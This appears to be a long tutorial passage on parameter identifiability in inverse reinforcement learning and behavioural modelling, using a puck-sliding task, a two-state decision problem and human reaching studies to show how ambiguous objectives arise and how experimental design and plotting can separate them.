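Most Bayesian software prints the marginal for each parameter. If the researcher's prior treats every β from 0.5 to 1 and every μ₀ from 0.1 to 5 metres as equally likely, as Straub and colleagues do when fitting, the marginal for β is about four times as high near 0.5 as at 1. A low β fits the data with a larger μ₀, and a given percentage error in μ₀ covers more metres when μ₀ is large, so more values of μ₀ fit a low β. Half of the probability lies below about 0.67, and only about 11 per cent lies above the true value of 0.9. If the prior were even in ln μ₀ instead of μ₀, the marginal would be flat. The data do not favour a low β in either case, so an estimate of about 0.67 would be a side effect of making the prior even in metres.

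The joint contour avoids both errors. At every value of μ₀, the region that fits the data at the 95 per cent level extends about 4 per cent above and below the curve β = 1.10/√μ₀. The contour shows that the data determine β√μ₀ well but do not determine β or μ₀ separately. When Straub and colleagues sampled the posterior, 90 slides at one level of visual noise gave less precise and more strongly correlated estimates of β and μ₀ than 90 slides split between two levels.

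Contours show two parameters at a time, and a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs, so researchers often draw samples from the whole posterior and plot every pair. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to sample whole reward functions. Earlier samplers proposed a reward and then had to solve the planning problem to find the value of each action, thousands of times. The new sampler proposes the action values and calculates the reward from them, which takes far less computation. Because it samples from the posterior itself, it need not assume a shape in advance and can reproduce a curved band, which an approximation that assumes a bell curve cannot.

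Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) explain in *On structural and practical identifiability* that samplers also struggle on ridges. On an endless flat ridge, a sampler wanders without converging. A narrow prior makes it converge but hides the problem, because the prior alone makes the posterior look well determined. They recommend such a prior only when it is based on real knowledge of the system.

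### The flat direction at a single point

A quicker test uses only the slopes of the model's predictions at the best fit. The Fisher information, which earlier measured how precisely choices determine one reward gap, is a matrix when there are several parameters. Each diagonal entry is the information about one parameter if all the others are known, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much the effects of two parameters overlap.

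For the 90 slides, using ln β and ln μ₀ as the parameters, the matrix is

| | ln β | ln μ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| ln β | 2,769 | 1,385 |
| ln μ₀ | 1,385 | 692 |

The first entry is 90 divided by the variance, 0.0325. Its inverse square root, 0.019, is the width of the slice on the logarithmic scale.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here the eigenvalue measures how sharply the likelihood falls as we move away from the best fit in that direction. One eigenvector points along (2, 1), which means raising ln β by two units for every unit of ln μ₀. Its eigenvalue is 3,462, so the data determine that combination well. The other points along (−1, 2) and has an eigenvalue of zero, so it is the flat direction. The predictions do not change if we raise μ₀ by about 10 per cent and lower β by about 5 per cent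 (0.10 more in ln μ₀ and 0.05 less in ln β).

The same calculation works with more parameters. An eigenvalue of zero suggests structural non-identifiability, while a small one suggests that the data only weakly determine some combination of the parameters. What counts as small depends on the units, so the parameters should be on comparable scales, such as logarithms, before we compare eigenvalues.

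Counting parameters is sometimes enough to predict a zero eigenvalue. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies controllers that plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again. When the system has one state variable and one control, the controller's action is a straight-line function of the state, with only a slope and an offset. If the cost has three unknown parameters, at least one eigenvalue must therefore be zero, however many states the researcher observes. Likewise, the puck model's five unknowns cannot all be recovered, because the slides supply only three numbers.

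### Where the local test fails

The matrix describes the likelihood only near one point, and a ridge can bend. If we use β and μ₀ instead of their logarithms, the flat direction at the best fit lowers β by 0.3 for every metre added to μ₀. Following it from μ₀ = 1.5 to μ₀ = 3 metres gives β = 0.45, but the ridge there is at β = 0.64. The predicted slides would be 29 per cent too short, an error that would be easy to detect with 90 slides. The straight line also understates the ambiguity. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, μ₀ runs from 1.2 to 2.8 metres on the line but from 1.2 to 4.9 metres on the ridge. Taking logarithms straightens this ridge, but we knew to do that only because we had the formula.

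The likelihood can also level off away from the best fit. Wieland and colleagues compare intervals computed from the Fisher matrix with profiles for five parameters, mostly from published models in synthetic biology. For one parameter, the matrix gave a finite interval even though the data did not limit the parameter on one side. For another, it gave a completely flat result, which wrongly suggested structural non-identifiability. The matrix-based interval was too wide for one of the remaining parameters and too narrow for another.

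A third failure occurs when the likelihood has separate peaks. Suppose a player tosses a coin before each slide and aims at a fraction β₁ of the distance after heads and β₂ after tails, and we see only the slides. The pairs (0.8, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.8) predict the same behaviour. The likelihood falls in every direction from each pair, so the matrix doesn't reveal the problem at either. Here the peaks differ only by a harmless swap of labels, but separate peaks can also represent quite different accounts of the agent. *Ten simple rules* shows a model with only two parameters, one for learning and one for working memory, whose likelihood has several peaks. A fitting program may report any of them as the best. The remedy is to start the fit from many points, keep the best result, and plot how it improves with the number of starts. When the curve has levelled off, more starts are unlikely to help.

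### Following the ridge with a profile

*Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) proposed the profile as a general test that works for curved ridges. Statisticians already used profiles to calculate confidence intervals. To calculate a profile, you fix one parameter, adjust all the others to get the best fit, record the likelihood, move the fixed parameter a little, and repeat.

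To read the result we need a threshold. For a 95 per cent interval, the usual rule keeps every value whose likelihood is at least 15 per cent of the peak, which is a drop of 1.92 in the log-likelihood. In the three-slide example at the start, β = 1 had 18 per cent of the peak likelihood, so it lies just inside the interval, which runs from 0.79 to 1.01. Raue and colleagues distinguish three shapes:

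- The profile crosses the threshold on both sides of the peak. The parameter is identifiable, and the crossings are the ends of its interval.
- The profile has a peak but never crosses the threshold on one or both sides. The parameter is practically non-identifiable.
- The profile is completely flat. The parameter is structurally non-identifiable.

If the model limits a parameter to a range, such as 0.5 to 1 for β, a profile that reaches the edge of that range without crossing the threshold means the same as one that never crosses it.

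Recording the other parameters along the profile shows which ones are compensating. In the puck example, plotting μ₀ against β traces the curve μ₀ = 1.215/β², so someone who did not know the formula could discover it. Raue and colleagues did this for a model of how a signal travels from a cell's surface to its nucleus. Four of the model's seven parameters had flat profiles. One of the four was the initial protein concentration, and its product with each of the other three stayed constant. The instruments recorded amounts in arbitrary units, so the data could not determine the absolute concentration.

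A fifth parameter, the rate at which a protein enters the nucleus, had a profile that levelled off at high values. The data gave a lower limit for the rate but no upper limit, whereas the curvature-based method gave an upper limit of about 1.4 in the model's units. Relying on that limit would have ruled out faster rates that fit the data.

Wieland and colleagues point out another advantage of profiles, which is that the interval is the same whether we work with β or ln β. But profiles require a new fit at every step, and the fits can go wrong. Two of the profiles of Raue and colleagues contain jumps, where the program moved from one local optimum to another. Tracing the partners of a parameter also gives a clear answer only if the flat set is a line. If all five of the puck's unknowns are free, the equally good fits form a two-dimensional surface, because the slides fix only three numbers.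 The profile of β is still flat, but at each step the program can choose among many equally good settings of the other unknowns, so its path has no particular meaning.

### A recovery study of reaching

In the simulated reaching task described earlier, Schultheis and colleagues had to recover the weights on final speed, final acceleration and effort. They first simulated movements with one set of weights and plotted the likelihood over two weights at a time, keeping the third fixed. The likelihood peaked very close to the true values.

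Those pictures are two-dimensional slices, so they could miss a ridge involving all three weights. To check for one, the researchers chose true values on a grid for two weights at a time, simulated 100 movements for each combination, and estimated all three weights together, repeating each case ten times. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the typical errors were 0.021 for speed, 0.024 for effort and 0.031 for acceleration, and stayed small over a wide range of true values. A ridge among the three weights would probably have produced much larger errors, unless the fits had started close to the true values.

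The errors also fell as the number of movements grew, roughly in proportion to the number raised to the power −0.78. On that trend, ten times as many movements would cut the error to about a sixth. Under the usual square-root rule it would fall only to about a third, so the trend may not continue for large samples. The method also approximates the likelihood. Schultheis and colleagues detected no bias from this down to errors of about 0.03, but a smaller bias might exist, and more movements would not remove it.

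### What a successful test leaves open

A researcher who wrongly assumes that the puck player expects targets centred on 1.5 metres will misjudge how much the player cares about effort. A recovery test would not reveal the mistake if the simulated players also expected targets centred there. The test would recover every β from 0.5 to 1 with errors of about 2 per cent, so the wrong answer would look reliable.

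*A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* describes recovery as a check that results are self-consistent, whether or not the model reflects reality. *Ten simple rules* calls successful recovery a best-case scenario, since the real process behind people's behaviour is probably much more complex than any model. In the reaching study, the wrong noise models produced large errors only because Schultheis and colleagues simulated one kind of noise and fitted another. A researcher who believed the noise was constant would have simulated constant noise too, and might well have recovered the weights.

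We can use the same trick on purpose, by simulating data from each candidate model and fitting all of them to it. *Ten simple rules* does this with five models of the slot-machine player, from one who presses buttons at random to one who combines learning with habit. The random model always fitted best when the data came from the random player, but the most complex model fitted its own data best only 30 per cent of the time. If the five models are equally likely beforehand, the complex model is 97 per cent likely to be the true one when it fits best, while the random model is only 54 per cent likely. This is because noisy behaviour from the other models often looks random, and the method of comparison penalises extra parameters. With less noise in the simulated choices, the models became much easier to distinguish. These percentages apply only to these five models.

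### Predictive checks and why rivals pass them

A posterior predictive check can help show whether any model on the list is adequate. The researcher draws parameter values from the model's posterior, simulates new data with each draw, and looks for patterns in the real data that the simulations do not reproduce.

The simulation should run without using the real agent's past choices. *Ten simple rules* describes an example by Palminteri and colleagues in which a simulated learner has to switch when the better option becomes the worse one. A model that only repeats earlier choices predicts each next choice better than one that responds to rewards, because the learner often repeats itself. But when the repeating model is simulated on its own, it ignores rewards and never learns to switch, so it fails this check despite its higher likelihood.

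For the puck, a check could reject the whole model. The model predicts the same scatter at every distance on a logarithmic scale, so the check would reject it for a player whose slides scatter by the same number of centimetres at 1 metre and at 5 metres. But the check cannot distinguish points on the ridge. For a target at 4 metres, β = 1 with μ₀ = 1.22, β = 0.8 with μ₀ = 1.90 and β = 0.5 with μ₀ = 4.86 all predict that the puck will typically stop at 2.15 metres, with 95 per cent of slides between about 1.5 and 3.1 metres. Simulating from the posterior draws players from all along the ridge, so they all pass or fail together.

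Testing the model on slides it has not seen does not help either, if they come from the same kind of trial. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this for their replanning controllers. Any two objectives that reproduce all the observed actions also produce the same actions at every state in the affine hull of the observed states, which is the line, plane or larger flat space that passes through them. If the state is a single number, observing two different states is enough to make the objectives produce the same actions everywhere. Outside the hull their actions may differ, and Jin and colleagues bound the error. In the puck model, where the average slide follows a straight line in logarithms, any two target distances fix the line. A researcher could fit the model to targets between 1 and 4 metres, predict the slides to 5 metres perfectly, and still not know whether the player dislikes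 effort.

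## Collect behaviour that tells rival objectives apart

When several objectives fit the recorded behaviour equally well, we need a situation in which they predict different behaviour. To find one, we can simulate every candidate objective in each situation we can arrange, and choose the situation where the predictions differ most relative to the scatter of single actions. The simulations need only a computer, so we can run them before inviting the first participant.

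### Two levels of light

When a puck player's visual error is σ = 0.2, a player who ignores effort and expects near targets slides the puck exactly like one who minds effort and expects farther targets. The table shows where three such players typically stop the puck for a target at 4 metres, in that light and in brighter light where σ = 0.1. The prior width is still 0.2 and the motor noise is still 0.15.

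| Player | Dim light (σ = 0.2) | Bright light (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1.0, μ₀ = 1.22 m | 2.15 m | 3.06 m |
| β = 0.9, μ₀ = 1.50 m | 2.15 m | 2.87 m |
| β = 0.8, μ₀ = 1.90 m | 2.15 m | 2.68 m |

In brighter light the player gives the prior less weight, and w falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The prior's pull shrinks with w, but the shortening due to effort stays the same. Moving the target instead would not help tell the objectives apart, because the three players' slides keep the same proportions at every distance.

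Once we subtract the known corrections for noise, each light level gives one equation. If the player has β = 0.9 and μ₀ = 1.5, they are

ln β + 0.2 ln μ₀ = −0.024 (bright)

ln β + 0.5 ln μ₀ = 0.097 (dim)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.3 ln μ₀ = 0.121, so μ₀ is 1.5 metres. Either equation then gives β = 0.9.

With 45 slides at each level, the estimates are β = 0.90 ± 0.04 and μ₀ = 1.5 ± 0.18 metres (± standard error). These margins come from a hand calculation that treats the slopes and the noise as known, so a real fit would be somewhat less precise. The two errors have a correlation of about −0.92, so a sample that makes β look too low almost always makes μ₀ look too high. The second light level has made the ridge much shorter, but it still runs in the same direction. If μ₀ were known, the same slides would give β to within 0.02.

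In simulation, Straub and colleagues got better estimates from this design than from 90 slides at either light level alone. Bright light alone fails because, by our formula, 90 bright slides would leave β anywhere between about 0.71 and 1 if μ₀ could be anything up to 5 metres.

The choice of levels matters as much as their number. With σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, the weights on the prior are 0.2 and 0.8, and the same 90 slides give β to within 0.03 and μ₀ to within 0.09. With σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4, the gap between the weights is as small as in the original design, and the slides give β only to within 0.07. If the player saw perfectly and ignored the prior, only the effect of effort would remain, so the design needs at least one condition close to that.

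### Changing how much the future counts

The two-state world, where an agent can stay or switch, had a similar ambiguity. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays or switches with equal probability in both states might have a reward of zero everywhere, or it might have the rewards of the deposit scheme (−9 for entering state 2, +1 for each further step there and +10 for leaving).

At a discount factor of 0.5, a refund one step later is worth 5 instead of 9. Entering state 2 then loses 4, so a softmax agent with temperature 1 stays in state 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 98 per cent. In state 2, leaving brings 10 at once, while staying one more step brings 1 now and a refund worth 5, so the agent leaves 98 per cent of the time. An agent with zero rewards still picks each action half the time. The probability of staying in state 1 six times in a row is about 90 per cent under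 the deposit scheme and less than 2 per cent under zero reward.

Ending the game at random has the same effect as making the agent less patient, which an experimenter cannot do directly. If the game stops with probability 4/9 after each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should weight the next step by 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. The experimenter could also observe a second, less patient agent that has the same reward.

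This one change removes every rival explanation, not only the deposit scheme. Suppose the agent chooses each action with equal probability at both discount factors. Let d be the value of state 2 minus the value of state 1 at 0.9, and d′ the same difference at 0.5. By the formula for all rewards that fit a softmax agent, the behaviour at 0.9 implies that staying in state 1 earns 0.9d more than switching, and the behaviour at 0.5 implies that it earns 0.5d′ more. The reward is the same at both discount factors, so 0.9d = 0.5d′. Comparing staying in state 2 with staying in state 1 in the same way gives 0.1d = 0.5d′. Therefore 0.9d = 0.1d, so d is zero and every action has the same reward.

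A small change in the discount factor would also work in principle. With discount factor γ, the deposit scheme makes the agent favour staying in state 1 by 9 − 10γ. At γ = 0.89 this is 0.1, so the agent stays 52.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. The researcher would need about 1,600 choices to see the difference clearly.

### When two settings are enough

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two softmax agents that have different discount factors or live in environments where actions have different effects. If the two settings differ enough to be what they call value-distinguishing, then either no single reward explains both policies or the reward that does is determined up to a constant. In one-dimensional control problems with quadratic rewards, changing the discount factor is always enough.

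Their definition is hard to check for a particular pair of environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. With n states and k actions, the unknowns are the two agents' value functions, which are 2n numbers in total. Requiring the two policies to share a reward gives one linear equation for each action in each state, or nk equations. The rank of the coefficient matrix is the number of independent equations. One combination of the unknowns always stays free, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. With m agents, the rank has to be mn − 1.

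In the two-state world, the matrix has four rows and rank 3, as the condition requires. The condition fails if every action moves the agent to the other state, because both actions then give the same equations. When only the discount factor differs, Rolland and colleagues show that the test reduces to comparing the effects of different actions, and that it matches the condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent.

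Rolland and colleagues observed one agent in a simulated 100-square grid where 40 per cent of moves went to a random neighbouring square, and another where 20 per cent did. The two grids met the rank condition, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. They could also recover it by changing only the discount factor.

When a researcher estimates the effects of actions from data, tiny errors can raise the rank of the estimated matrix. Two columns that are really identical will look slightly different, and the reward will wrongly pass the test for identifiability. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If each matrix of effects is accurate to within ε, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far it is from losing rank, must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount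 factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025. Cao and colleagues similarly point out that if the equations only just determine the reward, small errors in the estimated policies turn into large errors in the reward, as they did with γ = 0.89.

### What no number of environments reveals

Sometimes even an unlimited number of settings leaves the reward undetermined. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any world that contains an exogenous variable, which changes according to its own past and not the agent's actions, as weather does for a taxi driver. Suppose one driver gets a bonus of 5 on every sunny day, whatever they do, and another gets none. Rain may change the traffic and the fares, and the climate may differ between cities, but the two drivers will behave identically everywhere because neither can affect the weather.

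The puck task has the same feature. When the experimenter picks the target, the player has no control over its distance, so the player's behaviour doesn't reveal the term g(s) until the experimenter lets the player choose the target.

If the researcher cannot hand over control, there are two other remedies. The first is to restrict the form of the reward. Rolland and colleagues use a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes in ways it cannot influence. With 400 states, the rank had to be 799 but was only 552. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the corresponding condition held, and they recovered the three weights exactly.

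The second remedy is to predict behaviour in a third environment without identifying the full reward. This works if every reward consistent with the behaviour already observed leads to the same behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues show that this condition holds exactly when watching an agent in the third environment would not narrow the candidate rewards any further. In a grid with 400 states and a changing wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns did not identify the reward. But any reward that fitted all four gave the best policy under every other wind pattern, and observing a fifth agent did not narrow the candidates further. Observing the investing firm in two settings with small productivity shocks was enough to predict its behaviour under shocks more than ten times as large.

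### Letting the researcher build the environment

So far the researcher has taken the settings as given and checked whether they suffice, but Amin and Singh let the researcher design them. Their agent always acts optimally, so the researcher has to design settings that turn simple choices between two options into numbers.

Suppose first that the researcher can make any action lead anywhere. The method then has two stages:

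1. Pair up the states and let the agent, in each pair, either stay where it is or move to the other state. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. All pairs fit into one experiment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second series finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads for good to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble, lower the odds of the good outcome next time, and if it declines, raise them.

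The value of α at which the agent switches its choice gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). An agent that is indifferent at α = 0.3 values the state at 0.7. The search runs in all states at once, and each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best state, seven find the worst and seven more determine all the rewards to within 1 per cent of the range. The number of experiments grows logarithmically with the number of states. Only the reward's zero point and unit remain undetermined.

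An experimenter can't make one step to the left take a mouse to the far corner of its cage, so Amin and Singh also consider a researcher who can only choose from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. Before each experiment, the researcher calculates how many of the remaining reward functions each maze would rule out if the mouse behaved in the least informative way, and picks the maze with the largest number. Amin and Singh prove that this greedy rule learns almost as much as the best possible strategy, but needs more experiments than that strategy by a logarithmic factor.

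An experiment tested the approach on a 10 by 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The first step was to try to infer the rewards separately from each of 100 random mazes, using a standard method with various settings. Even the best attempt misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes by the greedy rule was effective at identifying the rewards.

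### Asking for one action at a time

Rebuilding the environment often takes too much work, and it is easier to ask the person what they would do in a particular situation. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) let a robot choose such questions. Someone who shows the robot how to put a vase in the middle of a table might want it in the middle, or be happy with it anywhere on the table. The robot could ask where the vase should go once the other objects have moved.

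The robot draws many reward functions from its posterior, which it calculates with a softmax model of the person. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward. For each state and each sampled reward, it calculates how much worse this policy would do than the best policy for the sampled reward. It then takes a high quantile of these losses in each state, such as the 95th percentile. The robot asks about the state where this quantile is largest, adds the answer to its data and repeats.

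The robot stops asking once the amount it is likely to lose by acting on its current best guess falls below a chosen threshold in every state. An earlier method asks wherever the sampled rewards disagree most about the right action, regardless of how much the robot would lose by choosing wrongly. In one example, the earlier method kept asking about squares from which the agent could not avoid one type of terrain, so the answer made little difference. The robot that chose its questions by likely loss moved on to asking about terrain it knew nothing about.

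Choosing the most informative question can take a lot of computing. In another test, the robot showed a short path and the person marked its good and bad parts. A method that chose paths by how much they would reveal about the reward learned more per question than the method of Brown and colleagues, but it took about 14 minutes to choose each path, compared with a hundredth of a second for theirs.

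The stopping rule limits losses in the environment where the robot asks its questions. If two rewards have the same best policy there, uncertainty about which is right adds nothing to the losses. In the two-state world with a discount factor of 0.9, the robot would stop at once, without having distinguished the zero reward from the deposit scheme. Anyone who wants to use the reward elsewhere should calculate the losses in the new environment as well. The rule also relies on the posterior, so if the assumed model of the person is wrong, the robot can stop early with the wrong answer.

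### Recording more of each action

A researcher can sometimes separate rival objectives by measuring more of what the agent already does. In dim light, our three puck players slide alike but judge distance differently. If we ask them how far away the target at 4 metres is, the formula predicts typical answers of about 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 metres. Every number takes the same effort to say, so the answers depend on the prior but not on β. We have to assume that each player uses the same prior for speaking as for sliding, and does not prefer guessing too low to guessing too high.

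In studies of movement, you can often record either just where the hand ends up or also how it gets there. Two weightings of effort and smoothness may bring the hand to the same endpoint at different speeds along the way, so recording the whole movement can help tell them apart. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues fitted shoulder and elbow angles together with their velocities in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used recordings of people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures, and seven candidate costs, including energy, joint acceleration and changes in torque.

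These recordings come from the study that had concluded energy made up a large share of the objective. In the new fits, energy had little weight and joint acceleration was the main cost. Mehrdad and colleagues point out that the earlier weights predicted the joint angles with an average error of about 15 degrees. When every combination of costs fits that badly, many fit about equally well, so the data may never have supported the conclusion about energy.

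Mehrdad and colleagues believe that the velocities helped to narrow the candidates, but they do not compare fits with and without them. Velocity can be calculated from a dense record of positions, so including it adds little information. It does force the fit to match the timing of the movement, which a fit to positions alone can get wrong with little added error. Forces and torques would add more information, and the team recommends recording them in future.

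### If the objective changes too

All these designs compare behaviour across conditions, so they depend on the agent's objective staying the same, but it may well change. A player who can hardly see the target may stop trying, and a mouse that has eaten in the first maze may care less about food in the second.

Straub and colleagues recommend choosing conditions between which the researcher can assume that either the priors or the costs stay fixed. The puck's formula requires both to stay fixed across the two light levels. If β or μ₀ took a different value in dim light, there would be three unknowns and only two equations. Suppose μ₀ is 1.5 throughout, but β drops from 0.90 in bright light to 0.85 in dim light because the player tries less hard. A researcher who assumes a constant β will infer β = 0.93 and μ₀ = 1.24. Although the model fits perfectly, the inferred β is higher than either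 true value.

Mixing bright and dim trials at random protects against slow changes such as tiredness, which then affect both levels equally. It does not help if the player gives up whenever the target looks faint. A third light level would give a third equation, which the researcher could use to test the assumption. At σ = 0.4, the player whose β has dropped to 0.85 would slide the puck about 6 per cent farther than the researcher would predict from the wrong estimates. With 45 slides at each level, chance errors in the prediction are about that large, so the researcher would need about 230 at each level to notice the difference.

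The theorem for sequential decisions contains a test of this kind, because it allows for the case in which no shared reward exists. If an agent tosses a coin in both states at a discount factor of 0.9, then at 0.5 it must stay in state 1 exactly as often as it leaves state 2, whatever its reward. If it instead chose to stay 98 per cent of the time when in state 1 but still tossed a coin in state 2, we would know that its reward, or something else we took to be constant, had changed. The test misses other changes. For example, an agent that cared about nothing at first and later came to dislike state 2 could behave just like one that had faced the deposit scheme all along.

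Larger worlds allow more such tests. A grid with 100 squares and four moves gives 400 equations, of which at most 199 can be independent, so at least 201 must be consistent with the rest. A changed reward would be unlikely to satisfy them all by accident. With noisy data, though, the researcher has to decide how much disagreement to attribute to chance.

Other things may differ between environments without harm if the researcher knows how they differ. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. It assumes that both environments have the same states, actions and reward, but allows the effects of actions, the discount factor and the temperature to differ. Because the demonstrations come from only one environment, the researcher must first choose a normalisation, which sets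 the average reward in each state under some reference way of acting. The two-environment designs do not need one, because the second set of observations takes its place.

The studies of reaching suggest that people's priorities may change within a single movement. In the 2025 study, Mehrdad and colleagues compared one set of seven weights for the whole reach with a separate set for each of eight phases. With separate sets, the average error in the joint angles fell from 10.4 to 5.6 degrees. Extra weights make a closer fit easier, but the error also fell on movements left out of the fit, from 10.9 to 7.0 degrees, and on a second person's movements, from 11.5 to 8.2 degrees. Joint acceleration mattered most at the start and end of the reach.

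In the 2026 study of 15 people, a single schedule of changing weights for all people and starting postures predicted the movements better than the earlier constant weights, which were specific to each person. The improvement ranged from less than one degree to more than eight, depending on the posture. Because the schedule itself is fixed, a researcher could still compare conditions by assuming that it carries over. Changing weights could also make up for a cost missing from the list. For example, none of the seven candidates rewards a precise stop. A person who cares about precision throughout would slow down near the target, which could look like a growing dislike of acceleration.

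## Plot the cost function over two variables

Few people can tell from a formula and its fitted weights how an agent will behave, so researchers usually plot the cost function they have inferred. The plot is usually a curve over one variable, with the others fixed or averaged, so two quite different objectives can have the same curve.

### A curve at one distance

Compare two puck players. The first has the original cost with β = 0.9. The second always wants to stop 20 centimetres short, perhaps because the puck must not touch the target. Their costs are

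A = 0.9(s − r)² + 0.1r²

B = (r − s + 0.2)²

For a target at 2 metres, A equals (r − 1.8)² + 0.36 and B equals (r − 1.8)². The plots of A and B against the stopping distance r are parabolas of the same shape, both lowest at 1.8 metres, with A 0.36 higher than B. The gap is a term of the kind g(s), which we cannot infer from slides to a given target. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the players want the same thing.

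| Target distance | Best slide under A | Lowest cost under A | Best slide under B | Lowest cost under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.09 | 0.8 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1.8 m | 0.36 | 1.8 m | 0 |
| 4 m | 3.6 m | 1.44 | 3.8 m | 0 |

The plot shows each cost as a height above a plane, with the target distance s on the x-axis and the stopping distance r on the y-axis. Each cost forms a long valley, and the best slides lie along its floor. The floor of A starts at the origin and has a slope of 0.9. The floor of B has a slope of 1 and lies 20 centimetres below the line of perfect hits. The two floors cross at a target distance of 2 metres, the only one at which the players behave alike.

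With a scatter of 30 centimetres, we could tell the players apart from a few dozen slides to a 4-metre target, but not from any number of slides to the 2-metre target.

Straub and colleagues illustrate the costs they inferred for three participants by plotting each cost against the response, with the target held fixed. A one-variable curve like this shows at a glance whether a participant minds overshooting more than undershooting, but not whether the participant falls short by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion.

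### Why averaging does not help

Averaging the cost over all target distances to get a single curve can hide even more. Suppose two people are carrying a table, and x and y are the heights of its two ends, each measured from the height its carrier finds comfortable and ranging from −1 to 1. One pair of carriers wants to keep the table level, so their cost is (x − y)². Another pair wants to keep their arms comfortable, so their cost is x² + y².

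If y is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, its average is 0 and the average of y² is 1/3. Averaging over y therefore turns both (x − y)² and x² + y² into x² + 1/3. Averaging over x in the same way turns both into y² + 1/3. The one-variable plots of the two costs are therefore identical, although (x − y)² is a diagonal valley and x² + y² is a round bowl. When x and y are both 1, the first cost is 0 and the second is 2. When one is 1 and the other is −1, the first cost is 4 and the second is still 2.

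Statisticians call the averaged curve a partial dependence plot and have long known about this weakness. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 observations in which an outcome rises steeply with one variable when a second is positive and falls just as steeply when the second is negative. The averaged curve of a model fitted to these data was nearly flat, as if the first variable had no effect.

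Their remedy is to draw one curve for each observation, keeping that observation's other variables fixed. In the simulation, the curves formed two bundles with opposite slopes. In data on Boston house prices, the averaged curve for the age of homes in a district was also largely flat, but the separate curves suggested that prices rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell with age where they had few.

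For the carriers who want a level table, each value of y gives a parabola with its lowest point at x = y. For the carriers who want comfortable arms, every parabola has its lowest point at x = 0, and only the heights differ. Goldstein and colleagues make this kind of difference easier to see by shifting the curves so that they all start from the same point. With every curve set to zero at x = −1, the comfort curves merge into one, while the level-table curves fan out and end anywhere between −4 and 4. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) joins the curves at the centre of the range instead, which also separates the two cases.

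### A test for when one-variable plots are enough

Two one-variable curves describe a cost completely only if the cost is a sum, f(x) + g(y). To check this, choose two values of each variable and calculate the mixed difference

c(x₁,y₁) − c(x₁,y₂) − c(x₂,y₁) + c(x₂,y₂)

This is the effect of changing x when y has its first value, minus the effect of the same change when y has its second value. For a sum, everything cancels and the result is zero. Conversely, suppose that the mixed difference is zero for every choice of values. If we fix a reference point (x₀, y₀) and rearrange, we get

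c(x,y) = c(x,y₀) + c(x₀,y) − c(x₀,y₀)

which is a curve in x, plus a curve in y, minus a constant. The two curves then contain everything there is to know about the cost.

For the table carriers, we can compute the mixed difference over the four corners where x and y are each 1 or −1. It is 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0 for the comfort cost and 0 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −8 for the level-table cost. For the puck, the mixed difference is −1.8(r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂) under A and −2(r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂) under B, so a single curve is not enough, and A and B differ.

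Adding any g(s) to the cost leaves the mixed difference unchanged, because each g(s) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This means that behaviour can reveal it. For a softmax player who sees the target perfectly and controls the puck exactly, the cost is −λ log p(r|s) + g(s), so the mixed difference is

−λ log [ p(r₁|s₁) p(r₂|s₂) / ( p(r₁|s₂) p(r₂|s₁) ) ]

A researcher can estimate this from how often the player stops near each of two points for each of two targets, without fitting a cost function first.

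The test also rules out one-variable plots for most tasks like the puck task. If a player's cost were f(r) + g(s), the best r would be the same wherever the target was. Whenever an agent adapts its action to its circumstances, a plot of its cost needs to show both.

One-variable plots are more promising when both variables describe burdens on the agent. In *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, participants squeezed a handle and rated how costly the effort was. Ratings rose with the duration and difficulty of the squeeze, with no significant interaction between the two (p = 0.96). Separate curves for duration and difficulty may therefore summarise these ratings fairly, although a test with 18 participants can easily miss a modest interaction.

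When costs are estimated, the mixed difference is never exactly zero. It combines four estimates, so its standard error is twice that of a single estimate if the estimates are independent and have equal standard errors. A mixed difference within about two standard errors of zero is compatible with an additive cost function.

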